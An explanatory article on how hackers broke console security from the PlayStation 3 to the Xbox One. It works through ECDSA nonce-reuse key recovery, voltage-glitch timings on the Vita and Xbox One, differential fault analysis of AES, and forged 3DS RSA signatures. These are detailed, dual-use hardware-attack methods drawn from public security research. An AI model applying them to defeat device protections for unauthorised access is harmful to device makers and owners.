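### The private key that was never in the console

Those keys could decrypt Sony's software, but signing new software required a private key that only Sony held. Sony used a signature method called ECDSA. Each signature consists of two numbers, *R* and *S*, which depend on four others:

- *e*, the hash of the program
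- *k*, Sony's private key
- *m*, a random number that the signer picks afresh for each signature and keeps secret
- *G*, a public point on a curve

The signer multiplies *G* by *m* and takes one coordinate of the result as *R*. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from *R* to *m*. The signer then calculates

*S* = (*e* + *kR*) / *m*

The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public prime number. One signature gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *m*. A second signature adds an equation, but normally also a new *m*, so there are still too many unknowns.

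Sony used the same *m* every time. Its signatures therefore all had the same *R*, and two of them give

*S*₁*m* = *e*₁ + *kR*
*S*₂*m* = *e*₂ + *kR*

Subtracting the second line from the first removes *k*:

*m* = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) / (*S*₁ − *S*₂)

Putting *m* back into the first line gives the private key:

*k* = (*S*₁*m* − *e*₁) / *R*

Suppose the private key is 7, the signer always uses *m* = 3, and *R* is 5. Two programs have the hashes 10 and 4. The prime is 23, but ordinary division works for these numbers.

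| | Hash | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| First program | 10 | *S*₁ = (10 + 7 × 5) / 3 = 15 |
| Second program | 4 | *S*₂ = (4 + 7 × 5) / 3 = 13 |

An outsider who sees only the hashes, *R* and the two signatures can calculate *m* = (10 − 4) / (15 − 13) = 3, and then *k* = (15 × 3 − 10) / 5 = 7. The first signature alone would not be enough, because it also fits a key of 1 with *m* = 1, a key of 4 with *m* = 2, and so on. Only *k* = 7 with *m* = 3 fits both signatures.

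The PlayStation 3 did not contain the private key *k*, because it needed only the matching public key. An owner who read every fuse and every byte of the boot ROM with an electron microscope would not have found it. The mistake was in the software that Sony used on its own premises. Better protection inside the chip might have delayed its discovery, since Sony encrypted its programs and the hackers had to extract keys from the console before they could use the signatures. Once they could use the signatures, they needed only school algebra to calculate *k*.

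The mistake would have been easy to avoid. *Console Hacking 2010*, a set of slides by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), includes the ECDSA code the group wrote for updates to its own Wii software. That code reads 30 new random bytes for each signature.

At the time of the talk on 29 December 2010, the group could sign the console's operating system and several other kinds of file, but not games. It also lacked the hypervisor's signing key, because it had not yet managed to read the program that loads the hypervisor. A signature made with a recovered key passes a console's checks just as one made by Sony does. Sony fixed the flaw in system version 3.56, according to the PS3 Developer wiki.

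### Does locking out Linux invite attack?

Steil appeared briefly in the same talk to argue that "Linux is inevitable". By this he meant that a maker can either support Linux or wait for hackers to break the lock in order to run it. He had first made the case at a 2007 talk, Steil and Domke's *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard*, with a table of how long various devices had lasted. This is the version from Steil's *Playstation 3 Hacking* (2010), without its descriptions of each security system:

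| Device | Year | Time to first break | Hackers' purpose, according to Steil |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | Unknown | Piracy |
| dbox2 (television receiver) | 2000 | 3 months | Linux |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Home-made software |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, home-made software |
| iPod | 2001 | Under 12 months | Linux |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Home-made software |
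| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | Home-made software |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, home-made software |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | Piracy, home-made software |
| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Home-made software, use on other phone networks |
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Home-made software |

Steil saw a clear link between the strength of a console's security and how long it lasted, with two exceptions. The GameCube's security was weak but lasted a year, which he attributed to hackers being busy with the more powerful Xbox. The PlayStation 3 lasted far longer than any other console, which he attributed to OtherOS, the feature that let owners run Linux. Hackers who wanted Linux already had it, and pirates, in his view, usually depended on those hackers' work. He argued for counting from when Sony closed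 the system, which gives about 12 months, the same as for the Xbox 360.

Steil himself said that correlation is not causation, but strength of design is a poor alternative explanation for why the PlayStation 3 took longer to break. Its hypervisor let unsigned code run, its isolated core decrypted programs for anyone, and its signatures revealed the signing key. The Xbox 360 had none of these faults and was still broken three years sooner. The PlayStation 3's design did look strong on paper, which may have put some people off.

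Sales are also a poor explanation for how quickly each device was hacked. The Wii was the best-selling console of its generation and was hacked early, which fits the idea that hackers go for the most popular target. But the Apple TV sold far fewer units than any of the three consoles and was hacked within two weeks.

The dates themselves are also open to dispute. In 2007 Steil gave the iPhone's time as one month, and in 2010 as 11 days. His single month for the Wii probably refers to early modchips that ran copied games, because bushing and marcan's announcement of *Console Hacking 2008* (2008) has the Wii's security holding out for over a year. For the Xbox 360 he did the opposite and left out the altered DVD drive software of May 2006, which ran copied games but not Linux. Felix Domke, his co-speaker in 2007, conceded in a comment that the drive perhaps deserved its own row. Counting each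 event from the console's release gives a more consistent picture:

| Console | Event | Months after release |
|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | Drive software runs copied games, May 2006 | 6 |
| Xbox 360 | Unsigned code in the hypervisor, November 2006 | 12 |
| Wii | Unsigned code demonstrated, December 2007 | 13 |
| PlayStation 3 | Hotz's glitch, January 2010 | 38 |
| PlayStation 3 | PSJailbreak, August 2010 | 45 |
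| PlayStation 3 | Fail0verflow's talk, December 2010 | 49 |

The PlayStation 3 still lasted about three times as long as its rivals, and that delay needs explaining. Steil's figure of 12 months depends more on his choice of dates. The three PlayStation 3 events came 4, 11 and 15 months after the release of the Slim, which shipped without Linux support. But owners of older models kept Linux until April 2010, and PSJailbreak appeared only four months later.

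The hackers' stated motives partly support Steil. Fail0verflow said it attacked the console because OtherOS had been removed, as GamesIndustry.biz reported in *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal*. Hotz's motive is less clear. He started after the Slim came out, but he also told reporters that the console was "supposed to be unhackable". Bushing had similarly called the Wii a "big flashing target" because nobody had yet hacked it, in Daily Scoop Online's *Interview with a Wii hacker* (2008). PSJailbreak was a commercial product, and Steil accepted that piracy seemed to be a key motive for it.

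Few owners seem to have wanted Linux for its own sake. Fail0verflow got it running again, even on the Slim, but the group later recalled in *Console Hacking 2015* that few people were interested beyond those who had already used OtherOS. Practically only pirates used the PlayStation 3 exploits the group released. This makes the motive look more like annoyance at Sony than a need for Linux, though it does not refute Steil, whose argument requires only that a few highly skilled people care.

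There were few such people, and I would give this more weight than Steil did. Several members of fail0verflow had spent 2007 and 2008 working on the Wii, and tmbinc had worked on both the Wii and the Xbox 360. Steil said the GameCube lasted so long because hackers were busy elsewhere, and the same may be true of the PlayStation 3. OtherOS probably also made it a lower priority for them, but the table isn't enough to separate the two effects, because the only other console in it with official Linux is the PlayStation 2, which modchip makers broke for piracy.

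Official Linux also had a drawback for Sony, because it let outsiders run their own code on the console, which Hotz needed to do for his glitch. Even before the Slim, hackers had used OtherOS to reach the 3D graphics that Sony had withheld, and Sony had to block them with an update.

Steil's prediction has since come true for some owners of the PlayStation 5, which went on sale in November 2020. Hackaday's *Running Linux On The PS5 With A Hypervisor Exploit* (2026) describes a project by Andy Nguyen that runs Linux on the console. The project supports only early models with system versions 3 and 4, and Sony seems to have at least partly fixed the flaw in version 5, in 2022. Steil set no deadline and did not say how many units had to be open, so it is unclear what result would have proved him wrong.

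## Secrets moved inside one chip: Vita, 3DS, PlayStation 4 and Switch, 2011–2026

Nintendo's 3DS and Sony's PlayStation Vita, handheld consoles released in Japan in 2011, each had their processors, boot ROM and keys on a single chip, called a system-on-chip. The key that Huang read off a bus in 2002 would never have left such a chip. Hackers still extracted the boot code of both consoles and also broke into the PlayStation 4 and the Switch. They did it by glitching the chip, attacking less protected chips around it, or exploiting mistakes in the boot ROM.

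### The wires that remained

In 2009 hobbyists could still tap a Nintendo handheld much as Huang had tapped the Xbox. HackMii's *dsi ram hax* (2009) describes a working DSi with every address, data and control line of its memory chip wired to an FPGA. The 3DS also had a separate memory chip. According to 3dbrew, a hacker called neimod unsoldered it and connected it to a home-made recording device.

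Sony closed that route on the Vita by stacking the memory on top of the processor. Yifan Lu, who studied the console for seven years, wrote in 2012 that nobody could tap this memory with conventional tools. The PlayStation 4 had separate memory chips again, connected by a very fast bus. In *Console Hacking 2016*, the hacker marcan warned designers not to assume that this bus was safe, though his group found an easier bus to attack.

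The flash chip that held the system software also stayed outside the processor. Its contents were encrypted, so recording them revealed little, but attackers could see from the traffic when the boot ROM read each block, and they used that timing to decide when to glitch the chip.

With the memory out of reach, Lu began with software. Sony let small developers write Vita programs that ran in a sandbox (a restricted environment) based on an open-source system called Mono. Mono's security rules came from a web browser plug-in, where they protected users from malicious developers. The rules therefore trusted the debugger, the tool developers use to inspect a running program. But on the Vita, the developer using the debugger was the person Sony wanted to restrict. After weeks of reading source code, Lu found that the debugger would call functions the sandbox was supposed to forbid, and used it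 to copy out the memory the program could reach.

Getting from there to the chip's security processor took six years and a chain of other software flaws. The boot ROM was the only layer that Lu and his collaborators could not break with software alone.

### Glitching the Vita

The security processor, which hackers nicknamed F00D, ran the boot ROM and handled encryption. Lu wanted to glitch it during startup, but could not aim at the signature check because he did not know when the check ran. He needed a target he could find without seeing the code, and a way to tell whether a glitch had worked.

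He found both in the first block that the boot ROM read from the flash chip. This block gave the bootloader's size, and the console restarted if it was more than 222 blocks. Lu guessed that the boot ROM set aside a fixed amount of memory for the bootloader. If a glitch made the processor skip the size check, an oversized bootloader would overwrite whatever came after that memory. He would also know at once that the glitch had worked, because the console would start reading the bootloader instead of restarting.

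*Injecting Software Vulnerabilities with Voltage Glitching* (Lu, 2019) describes the attack. Lu used a ChipWhisperer, an open-source tool that can briefly short-circuit a chip's power supply. It monitored the wires to the flash chip, waited a set number of clock cycles after the first block, and then short-circuited the supply for a set number of cycles. A script tried every combination of delay and length overnight. The glitch worked with a delay of 40,800 to 40,820 cycles and a length of 45 to 55 cycles. At the 12 MHz clock that Lu supplied, this meant a pulse of about 4 microseconds after a wait of 3.4 milliseconds. The same settings worked more than 80 per cent of the time, as long as nobody touched the equipment.

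Sony had expected attackers to time the console's restarts, which could have shown them which check had failed, so it made the boot ROM wait a random time before restarting. The delay did not hinder Lu, who was watching the flash chip.

Hackers had already used almost the same attack on Nintendo's Wii U. Its boot ROM seemed to have no bugs, so they created one by glitching a size check (derrek, naehrwert and nedwill, 2016, *Nintendo Hacking 2016*). The glitch worked about half the time.

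The oversized bootloader overwrote the code F00D was running, so Lu could run his own code. But the boot code ran from the same memory and erased each secret after using it, and the overflow destroyed part of what he wanted to read.

Lu then switched to a glitch that needed much less precision. When a processor tries to run an invalid instruction, it jumps to a fixed address to handle the error. On the Vita, that address was in the space where the boot ROM loaded the bootloader, so he could put his own code there. Corrupting almost any instruction would then make the processor run his code. With this method, and three software flaws for the last part, he recovered 16,320 of the boot code's 16,384 bytes. He inferred that the other 64 were mostly one repeated instruction.

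Lu later repeated the attack on a rare prototype Vita, one of two that had turned up at a Chinese landfill. *Glitching a $20k Piece of History* explains that the prototype's flash chip was directly underneath the processor, on the other side of the board. The wires between them ran through the board, where Lu could not reach them, so he had to find another way to time the glitch. There were 814,000 possible moments, and trying them all at about 45 seconds each would have taken more than a year.

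He narrowed down the moments to try by changing one word of the bootloader in memory while the security processor was copying it. The processor copied the new value only if it had not yet reached that word. By repeating this for many words, he found when the copying paused for the size check. That left only 400 moments to try, or about five hours of attempts. The whole project took two weeks.

### Recovering keys that software could not read

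The Vita's most important keys were built into a separate circuit for AES, a standard symmetric cipher, rather than stored in the boot code. Software could use this circuit to encrypt data with the key in a numbered slot, but could not read the key. The console also switched off most of the slots early in start-up. If hackers took over a running console and used it to decrypt Sony's software, Sony could release an update that used a slot the hackers could not access.

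Lu first tried to work out the keys from tiny changes in the chip's power use, but gave up after a couple of months because memory traffic drowned out the signal. He then turned to differential fault analysis, in which an attacker encrypts the same data several times, disturbs the cipher near the end of some runs, and compares the faulty outputs with the correct one.

A toy cipher with numbers from 0 to 7 shows why the errors reveal the key. Its last step looks up a number in a public table, then combines the result with a secret key using ⊕.

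| Number going in | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result from the table | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Change in the result if a glitch flips the lowest bit going in | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Change in the result if a glitch flips the middle bit going in | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose the correct output is 5. Flipping the lowest bit changes it to 6, and flipping the middle bit changes it to 1. The key is the same each time, so it cancels out when the attacker compares the outputs: 5 ⊕ 6 = 3 and 5 ⊕ 1 = 4. Flipping the lowest bit causes a change of 3 only if the number going in was 4 or 5, and flipping the middle bit causes a change of 4 only if it was 5 or 7, so the number must have been 5. The table turns 5 into 6, and the correct output was 5, so the key is 6 ⊕ 5 = 3.

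AES uses a table like this in every round, and the Vita's 256-bit version has 14 rounds. A real attacker does not know which bits a glitch flipped. But AES also mixes its bytes, so an error in one byte spreads to four in a fixed pattern. This gives the attacker four equations that depend on the same unknown error.

In *Attacking Hardware AES with DFA*, Lu (2019) reports that to get the key for the last round, he needed the correct output and two faulty ones, each with an error in a single byte at the right round. He repeated the attack one round earlier to get the other half of the 256-bit key. To find the right moment, he practised with a key he already knew and worked backwards from each faulty output to see where the error had begun.

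Some glitches corrupted more than one byte, and he could not tell from the output which ones had. An unsuitable pair of faulty outputs normally gave no solution, so his program tried every pair. If one glitch in four is suitable, an attacker needs about eight outputs to get two suitable ones, and eight outputs make only 28 pairs.

For about a fifth of the slots, Lu never got a suitable one-byte error. On a whim, he replaced the correct output with another faulty one, and the calculation worked. He later proved that this works because an error that appears in all three outputs cancels out, as the key does in the toy cipher.

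Thirty of the slots held master keys. The circuit would use these only to make new keys for other slots, so Lu could not see the output. Another hacker, David Morgan, had found a flaw that exposed it. The circuit worked on 16 bytes at a time, and if software gave it fewer, it filled the gap with bytes left over from its last result. Lu could therefore recover a hidden output four bytes at a time, in at most 4 × 2^32 = 2^34 guesses. A rented computer with 72 processor cores needed about 15 seconds for each output.

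Lu recovered 278 keys, 248 ordinary keys and the 30 master keys. His blog post on the same work gives 238 ordinary keys. According to both accounts, he missed two, which encrypted the storage of one particular console and would have been useless on any other. The project took half a year of spare time and ruined nine motherboards. It cost less than $1,000, including about $10 for 500 core-hours of rented computing.

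Owners gained little from the keys directly, because they could already run home-made software by attacking the operating system. Lu mainly wanted the key that decrypted the bootloader, so that Sony could not hide code in future updates. Some of the 278 keys were the same in every Vita, so nobody else had to repeat the work to get those.

### A hash compared with itself

The 3DS had a main processor and a security processor on one chip, each with its own boot ROM. Nintendo put the keys and the important code in one half of each ROM, and the console locked that half before it started the system software.

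Derrek and his colleagues read the locked half of the security processor's ROM in the summer of 2015. They knew from the readable half that an invalid instruction made the processor jump to an address in ordinary memory. That memory kept its contents through a restart, as the Wii's had, until the boot ROM wrote its own error-handling code there. The hackers put their code at that address, restarted the console and glitched the processor before the boot ROM overwrote their code. The processor ran it while the whole ROM was still readable.

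The ROM contained a serious mistake in how it checked RSA signatures. An RSA signature contains the signed hash, preceded by padding and a few fields giving the length of each part. Nintendo's code added up these lengths to find the hash, but never checked that the total stayed inside the signature. An attacker could choose lengths that directed the code past the signature, to the hash the console had just calculated and stored in memory. The console then compared that hash with itself, which always gave a match.

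The three hackers announced the flaw in December 2016 and estimated that it affected over 60 million consoles, but they kept the details secret. Scire, Mears and colleagues (2018), in *Attacking the Nintendo 3DS Boot ROMs*, worked them out without having seen the locked code. They examined the flash chips of many consoles and pieced together deleted fragments of the software Nintendo had used in the factory, which contained a similar signature check. A signature forged for the factory software failed on the boot ROM, but the console showed a black screen instead of the blue one that a bad signature normally produced. From this they inferred that the ROM had read from the wrong place, outside the signature.

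They calculated that the right place had to be one of 128. They still had no private key, so they could not make a signature that decoded to a chosen result. But anyone can pick a random number *s* as a signature and calculate what the console will decode it to:

*m* = *s*^65537 mod *n*

Here *n* is part of Nintendo's public key, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. Nintendo's code also barely checked the padding, so only a few bytes of *m* had to be right. About one random signature in 8 trillion qualified. A search using a few PCs with good graphics cards and two rented servers produced six qualifying signatures, one for each of Nintendo's public keys, in about nine days. All models had the same boot ROM, and a forged signature would work for any software, so nobody had to repeat the search.

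Nintendo had apparently noticed the weak padding check before the 3DS went on sale. Scire and colleagues found a strict check in every public version of the system software, starting with 1.0.0. By then Nintendo had finalised the boot ROM, where it could not correct the mistake later.

### Going around the PlayStation 4's main chip

Sony released the PlayStation 4 in late 2013. Its main chip, made by AMD, combined processor and graphics, but the southbridge was still a separate chip. The two communicated over PCI Express, the type of link that connects expansion cards in a PC. Marcan's group, fail0verflow, cut this link and put its own equipment in between. The group connected the southbridge to a PC, which treated it as an expansion card, and connected the main chip to an FPGA board that imitated the southbridge.

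fail0verflow at first connected the two halves through a serial port, which carried at most about 11,500 bytes a second, about 35,000 times slower than the bus Huang recorded in 2002. Huang had to keep up with the Xbox because he was only recording its traffic. A PCI Express device is allowed to reply slowly, so the PlayStation 4 waited for fail0verflow's equipment.

Devices on this link can write directly to the main memory. A circuit in the main chip limited which parts they could reach, but only in blocks of 64 KB. When Sony's software read a small piece of data from the flash chip, it opened a whole block of memory to the southbridge. That block also held the record of where the processor should continue after its current task. By changing this record, the group ran its own code and copied out the operating system and the web browser. Hackers could then look for flaws in that software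 that ordinary owners could exploit without cutting any wires.

fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 1* describes an attack on the southbridge itself. The group fed its boot ROM many different blocks of data to decrypt and measured the power it used each time. A chip's power use varies slightly with the data it handles, so the right guess for a key byte predicts the measurements better than the wrong ones. This lets an attacker find a key one byte at a time, as the timing attack on the Xbox 360 did with a hash. Power measurements had failed on the Vita, but here the group could slow the chip's clock from 100 MHz to about 8.

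One key came from fuses that the chip made unreadable early in start-up, so even the group's own code on the southbridge could not read it. But the group recovered this key from power measurements too, because the boot ROM used it to process a value the group could change.

Sony had protected the southbridge's software only with symmetric keys, not the public-key signatures Huang had recommended for the Xbox. The group could therefore make new start-up code that the chip would accept, as well as read the existing code. Sony made the boot ROM harder to read in a later southbridge, but PSDevWiki reports that nearly the same methods still worked. fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 4* describes another attack on the southbridge that worked on every version of the console and its software released by then.

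The system controller, a small chip that manages power and starts the other processors, was easier to glitch. It was a standard Renesas microcontroller with a Sony label. According to fail0verflow's *PS4 Aux Hax 2*, the group bought a nearly identical chip on a development board, copied its built-in code and searched for a good target.

Sony had disabled debugging on the controller. If someone requested it, the chip sent an error message and entered an endless, empty loop. A voltage glitch could force the chip out of the loop, after which it continued as if debugging were allowed. The glitch didn't need careful timing, because the chip stayed in the loop until a glitch succeeded.

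The chip still required a ten-byte password for most debugging commands. The group glitched this check for a single command, which wrote a short program into memory and changed a nearby byte that recorded whether the user had given the password. The next command could then run the program, which copied out everything the controller stored.

That included the password, which was the same in every PlayStation 4 controller, so anyone who knew it needed only the easy glitch. The group also got the keys for making lasting changes to the controller's software and the keys that protected a record of the console's system version. The main chip had encrypted this record with its own key, but an attacker with the controller's keys could restore an old copy of it and return the console to older software with known flaws. The Xbox 360 had counted its updates in fuses to prevent such downgrades.

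### The Switch's recovery mode

Nintendo built the Switch, released in 2017, around Nvidia's Tegra X1. The chip's boot ROM has a recovery mode that lets a factory load software over USB onto a new or broken device. This mode was supposed to accept only signed software.

In April 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin published a flaw in this mode, as The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported. A connected computer could request the device's status and choose how much data the boot ROM copied in reply. It could choose up to 65,535 bytes, according to TechCrunch, far more than the space available. The extra data overwrote other memory and made the processor run the sender's code.

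Owners did not have to open the console or measure any signals, but they had to repeat the procedure each time they started it. Temkin pointed out in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the attack code ran before the chip locked anything, so it could also read the secrets in the fuses. Keeping the secrets inside one chip did not protect them, because the attack came through the console's ordinary USB port.

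fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* says the mistake was so obvious that several people had discovered it independently. The group released its own exploit partly because it expected a seller of piracy modchips to release one if the group did not.

Every Switch sold up to then had the flaw, and no update could remove it. MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices, uses the Switch as an example of an unpatchable root of trust and notes that owners of such devices may have to replace them. Replacement can help a company whose own equipment is at risk, but it was of no use to Nintendo, because the people who would have had to replace their consoles were the ones who wanted to run unapproved software.

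Nintendo began selling consoles with a corrected boot ROM in 2018. By 2020 Team Xecuter, which had also made modchips for the Xbox 360, was selling modchips for the corrected models. American prosecutors charged three of its members shortly afterwards. The Switch modchips glitched the processor's supply voltage, so they did not need a mistake in the code, but they had to be soldered inside each console, which was much less convenient than using a USB cable. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (2021) examined the same type of attack on the Tegra X2, the next chip in Nvidia's series.

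The Switch 2 followed in June 2025. Within a day the developer David Buchanan had run a small program of his own on it, but only inside one ordinary process, without control of the operating system. The demonstration did not show whether the new boot ROM has a flaw or can withstand a glitch.

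## The Xbox One's twelve years and the PlayStation 5 keys, 2013–2026

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and for more than twelve years no outsider publicly took full control of one. Markus Gaasedelen, who had read the first Xbox's boot ROM through its debug port in 2023, then did so with two voltage glitches. He presented the method, called Bliss, at the RE//verse security conference in March 2026. Bliss lets an owner run any code on the console. Someone had published the boot keys for Sony's PlayStation 5 on 31 December 2025, but those keys only let people read Sony's code.

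### A design that treats the owner as the attacker

According to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*, Chen began working on Xbox security in 2011 and helped design the new console with AMD, which made its main chip. 3mdeb compared the job to building a nuclear shelter on hostile territory and making it easy to enter for anyone with the right key.

In the 2019 talk, Chen said that hackers had modified every earlier console to play copied games, but that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 had gone almost six years without this happening. The claim was doubtful for the PlayStation 4, because fail0verflow had run its own code on it by 2016.

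Chen's team assumed that an owner could read and change anything outside the main chip. A small security processor inside that chip starts before the processor that runs games. It reads the start-up code from flash, decrypts it, puts it in memory and then lets the game processor start.

Microsoft could replace almost everything that ran after the boot ROM. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of Gaasedelen's RE//verse talk, explains that the company signed the firmware, hypervisor, kernel and programs separately and tied them to keys that changed between versions. So a hacker who broke one version could not decrypt the next.

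The console also used attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the console's hardware and the software it is running. This let Microsoft's online service refuse consoles that had not installed an update, as Mike Hearn explains in his summary of the talk in crtasm's Hacker News thread, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*.

Microsoft aimed to make an attack on the Xbox One cost more than it returned, which is easier than making one impossible. If a pirate would otherwise buy ten games at $60 each, piracy is worth $600, and few people will pay more than that for a modchip and its installation. This calculation leaves out hackers who want the challenge or prestige, and they had done much of the work of breaking into earlier consoles.

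### What protected the boot ROM

The boot ROM held about 64 KB, including some 19 KB of program code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Its main defences were these, with most of the exact counts from The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a blog's retelling of the talk:

- **Two signatures.** The next program needed a valid RSA signature and a valid signature of a second kind, so breaking one method would not be enough.
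- **Memory protection.** A circuit divided memory into 12 regions and limited which of them each part of the code could use. An attacker who took over the part that read the flash chip could not reach the rest.
- **Random delays.** The code paused 37 times for unpredictable periods. About half of the roughly 300,000 instructions in each run did nothing except waste time.
- **No debug ports.** Microsoft disabled the serial and JTAG ports. It also used fuses to switch off the status codes that had shown Xbox 360 hackers when to send their pulse.
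- **Checkpoints.** At 13 points the code updated a running hash of the steps so far, and the console restarted if a step was missing.
- **Error detection.** Extra bits stored with each instruction revealed whether the processor had misread it.

Microsoft had also removed the two features that made the Xbox 360 easy to glitch, which were a reset line that attackers could disturb and a way to slow the processor's clock.

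Hearn says the code had no bugs. Someone had already recovered it by photographing the chip under an electron microscope and converting the pictures into bits, a method Huang had rejected in 2002 because of the cost. Reading the code helped Gaasedelen plan an attack, but he still needed to make the processor run the code incorrectly.

### The right power rail

Gaasedelen had never glitched a chip when he started in early 2024. A large chip has several power lines, called rails, and he had to find the one that fed the security processor. He measured small changes in the current on each rail while the console started up, and concluded that the northbridge core rail was probably the right one.

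Reports differ on which rail he glitched. A press account that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* names the CPU rail. Semiconductor Engineering, which reproduces slides from the talk, names the northbridge rail. Torus also names the northbridge rail in *Achieving Bliss Part 1*, and repeated the first stage of the work by glitching it, which is strong evidence that it is the right one. The two rails are easy to confuse because AMD built the Xbox One's northbridge into the main chip, next to the processors, rather than making it a separate chip.

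Gaasedelen's first successful glitch switched the status codes back on. Early in the start-up, the boot ROM sets up the pins that carry these codes, and just afterwards it checks the fuses to see whether to send them. The pins float and pick up a little electrical noise until they are set up, and then sit at exactly zero volts. Gaasedelen used this change to time his glitch, connecting the rail to ground for 100 to 200 nanoseconds. The processor got the fuse check wrong, and the codes appeared.

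Torus's experience shows the skill involved. The rail normally carries 1.2 volts and up to 4 amps, and the motherboard's regulators and capacitors quickly refill any dip. Even after Torus removed some capacitors, the first transistor lowered the voltage only to 1.0 volts. Two better transistors stacked on top of each other lowered it to 0.6, but the voltage shot up after each pulse and the console restarted. After Torus added a small circuit to soften the end of the pulse, a dip to about 0.4 volts produced the right error. The pulse worked about 146 or 151 nanoseconds after the signal, and the best delay seemed to change with the temperature.

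### Two glitches in one start

The status codes were a research aid. The finished attack uses two other glitches:

1. Before the boot ROM gets going, the chip reads three fuse lines. Each reading causes a dip of about 50 millivolts, which the attacker's equipment amplifies into a clean timing signal.
2. About 268 microseconds later, the equipment sends the first glitch. The security processor is working through a loop that sets up the 12 memory regions. The glitch makes it leave the loop early and skip the instruction that turns memory protection on.
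3. The boot ROM starts copying the header of the next program from the flash chip, where the attacker has already put altered data. The second glitch disturbs the end of this copy.
4. The processor jumps into the altered header and runs the attacker's code. With memory protection off, that code can change values saved by the most privileged part of the boot ROM, and so take over the whole security processor.

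The second glitch targets the last step of a copy routine. The routine first saves the contents of the registers, including the address where the program should continue afterwards. It then uses the registers to copy data, and finally restores their saved contents. If a glitch spoils that last step, the registers still hold data from the flash chip, and the processor uses part of it as the address.

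Gaasedelen tested this by filling the header with a repeating pattern. When a glitch succeeded, the processor tried to jump to an address beginning with 5858, which came from his pattern. He saw the resulting error code on a slow bus he was monitoring.

The random delays would have defeated an attacker who counted from power-on. Gaasedelen instead timed each glitch from an event shortly before it, as Lu had done on the PlayStation Vita. The fuse readings were nearly 6,000 times as precise a reference as the console's "power good" signal, because the delay after them varied by only 175 nanoseconds from one start to the next, while the signal varied by up to a millisecond.

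Both glitches come before the signature checks, so the attacker does not have to forge either signature. The checkpoints evidently did not detect the missing memory protection, because the start-up continued.

### The odds

Each of the two glitches works about once in 100 starts. If they are independent, both work in about 1 in 10,000 starts.

Adding the second glitch therefore multiplies the average number of tries by 100. Each failure sends the console back to the beginning, so the attack takes an average of 100 × 100 = 10,000 tries. If an attacker could keep the result of the first glitch and retry only the second, the average would be 100 + 100 = 200.

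The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − 0.9999^*n*:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success | Time at one try a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.8 hours |
| 23,000 | 90% | 6.4 hours |
| 46,000 | 99% | 12.8 hours |

The CyberSec Guru reports that Gaasedelen's equipment usually succeeded within 1 to 30 minutes. Either it made between five and six tries a second, enough to fit an average of 10,000 into 30 minutes, or its final settings worked more than 1 per cent of the time. Either is possible, since the equipment can abandon a failed try almost at once.

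These odds apply only after the attacker has found the right delay and length for each pulse, and that search took millions of starts. At one start per second, a million take eleven and a half days. By contrast, Lu had found the settings for the Vita in a single night. Turning off memory protection changed the conditions for the second glitch, so Gaasedelen had to search for its timing again. The constant restarting wore out several ordinary flash chips, which he replaced with an industrial type.

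### What Bliss opened, and on which consoles

Bliss gives an attacker control before the chip has transformed its keys or checked for outdated software. In the talk, Gaasedelen copied the data from the console's fuses and decrypted each later stage of the start-up code. Microsoft can't fix the flaw Bliss exploits with an update.

Repeating the attack takes far less equipment than developing it did. The CyberSec Guru lists a cheap microcontroller, a transistor and three or four soldered wires, and the owner must also remove some capacitors. Parts like these cost far less than $600, so Microsoft had made the attack expensive to develop but not to repeat. An owner would still need software to make use of the access. Gaasedelen said the purpose was repair and preservation, not piracy. For instance, the console accepts only its own disc drive, and Bliss could let an owner fit a replacement.

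Hearn thought someone could turn Bliss into a modchip, but that its users might have trouble online. An attacker who controls the boot ROM can make the console report false information about its software. Microsoft could still recognise the console as a 2013 model, though, and treat it with more suspicion.

Bliss works only on the original 2013 design. The later One S and One X are unaffected, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. By the end of 2014, Microsoft had turned on circuits that detect sudden voltage drops, according to The CyberSec Guru. Weston's Microsoft slides, *Hardening With Hardware* (2018), list glitch protection among the One X's features. According to a Hacker News commenter, Gaasedelen suspects that an attacker could glitch the check that decides whether these detectors are on, but nobody has demonstrated this.

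### Strong design or weak motive?

The Xbox One may have lasted twelve years simply because few people had a reason to hack it. Microsoft offered an official developer mode in which owners could run home-made software and emulators of older consoles. Most Xbox games also came out on the PC, so pirates could copy them there. One Hacker News commenter concluded that this lack of interest was Microsoft's best protection.

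Developer mode seems to have been partly a security measure. Another Hacker News commenter recalled a Microsoft developer calling it a deterrent meant to separate hobbyists from pirates. Steil had argued for much the same approach since 2007.

Gaasedelen's experience partly supports this explanation. He was new to glitching and broke the console in about two years, so perhaps nobody had made a comparable effort in the previous ten. But he also had help that was not available in 2013. He used AI to write programs that simulated the boot ROM and the parts around it, so he could test ideas without more hardware. Circuit diagrams of the motherboard had leaked four or five years earlier, and someone had recovered the boot ROM's code.

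Other hackers had tried before Bliss. One group published an exploit called Collateral Damage, which took over the kernel in one part of the system, and others obtained decrypted copies of games. One of the exploit's developers, landr0id, did not consider it a proper hack because it never reached the host operating system, which sits above the hypervisor and manages the rest. Interested and capable people had therefore got through one layer but not the next.

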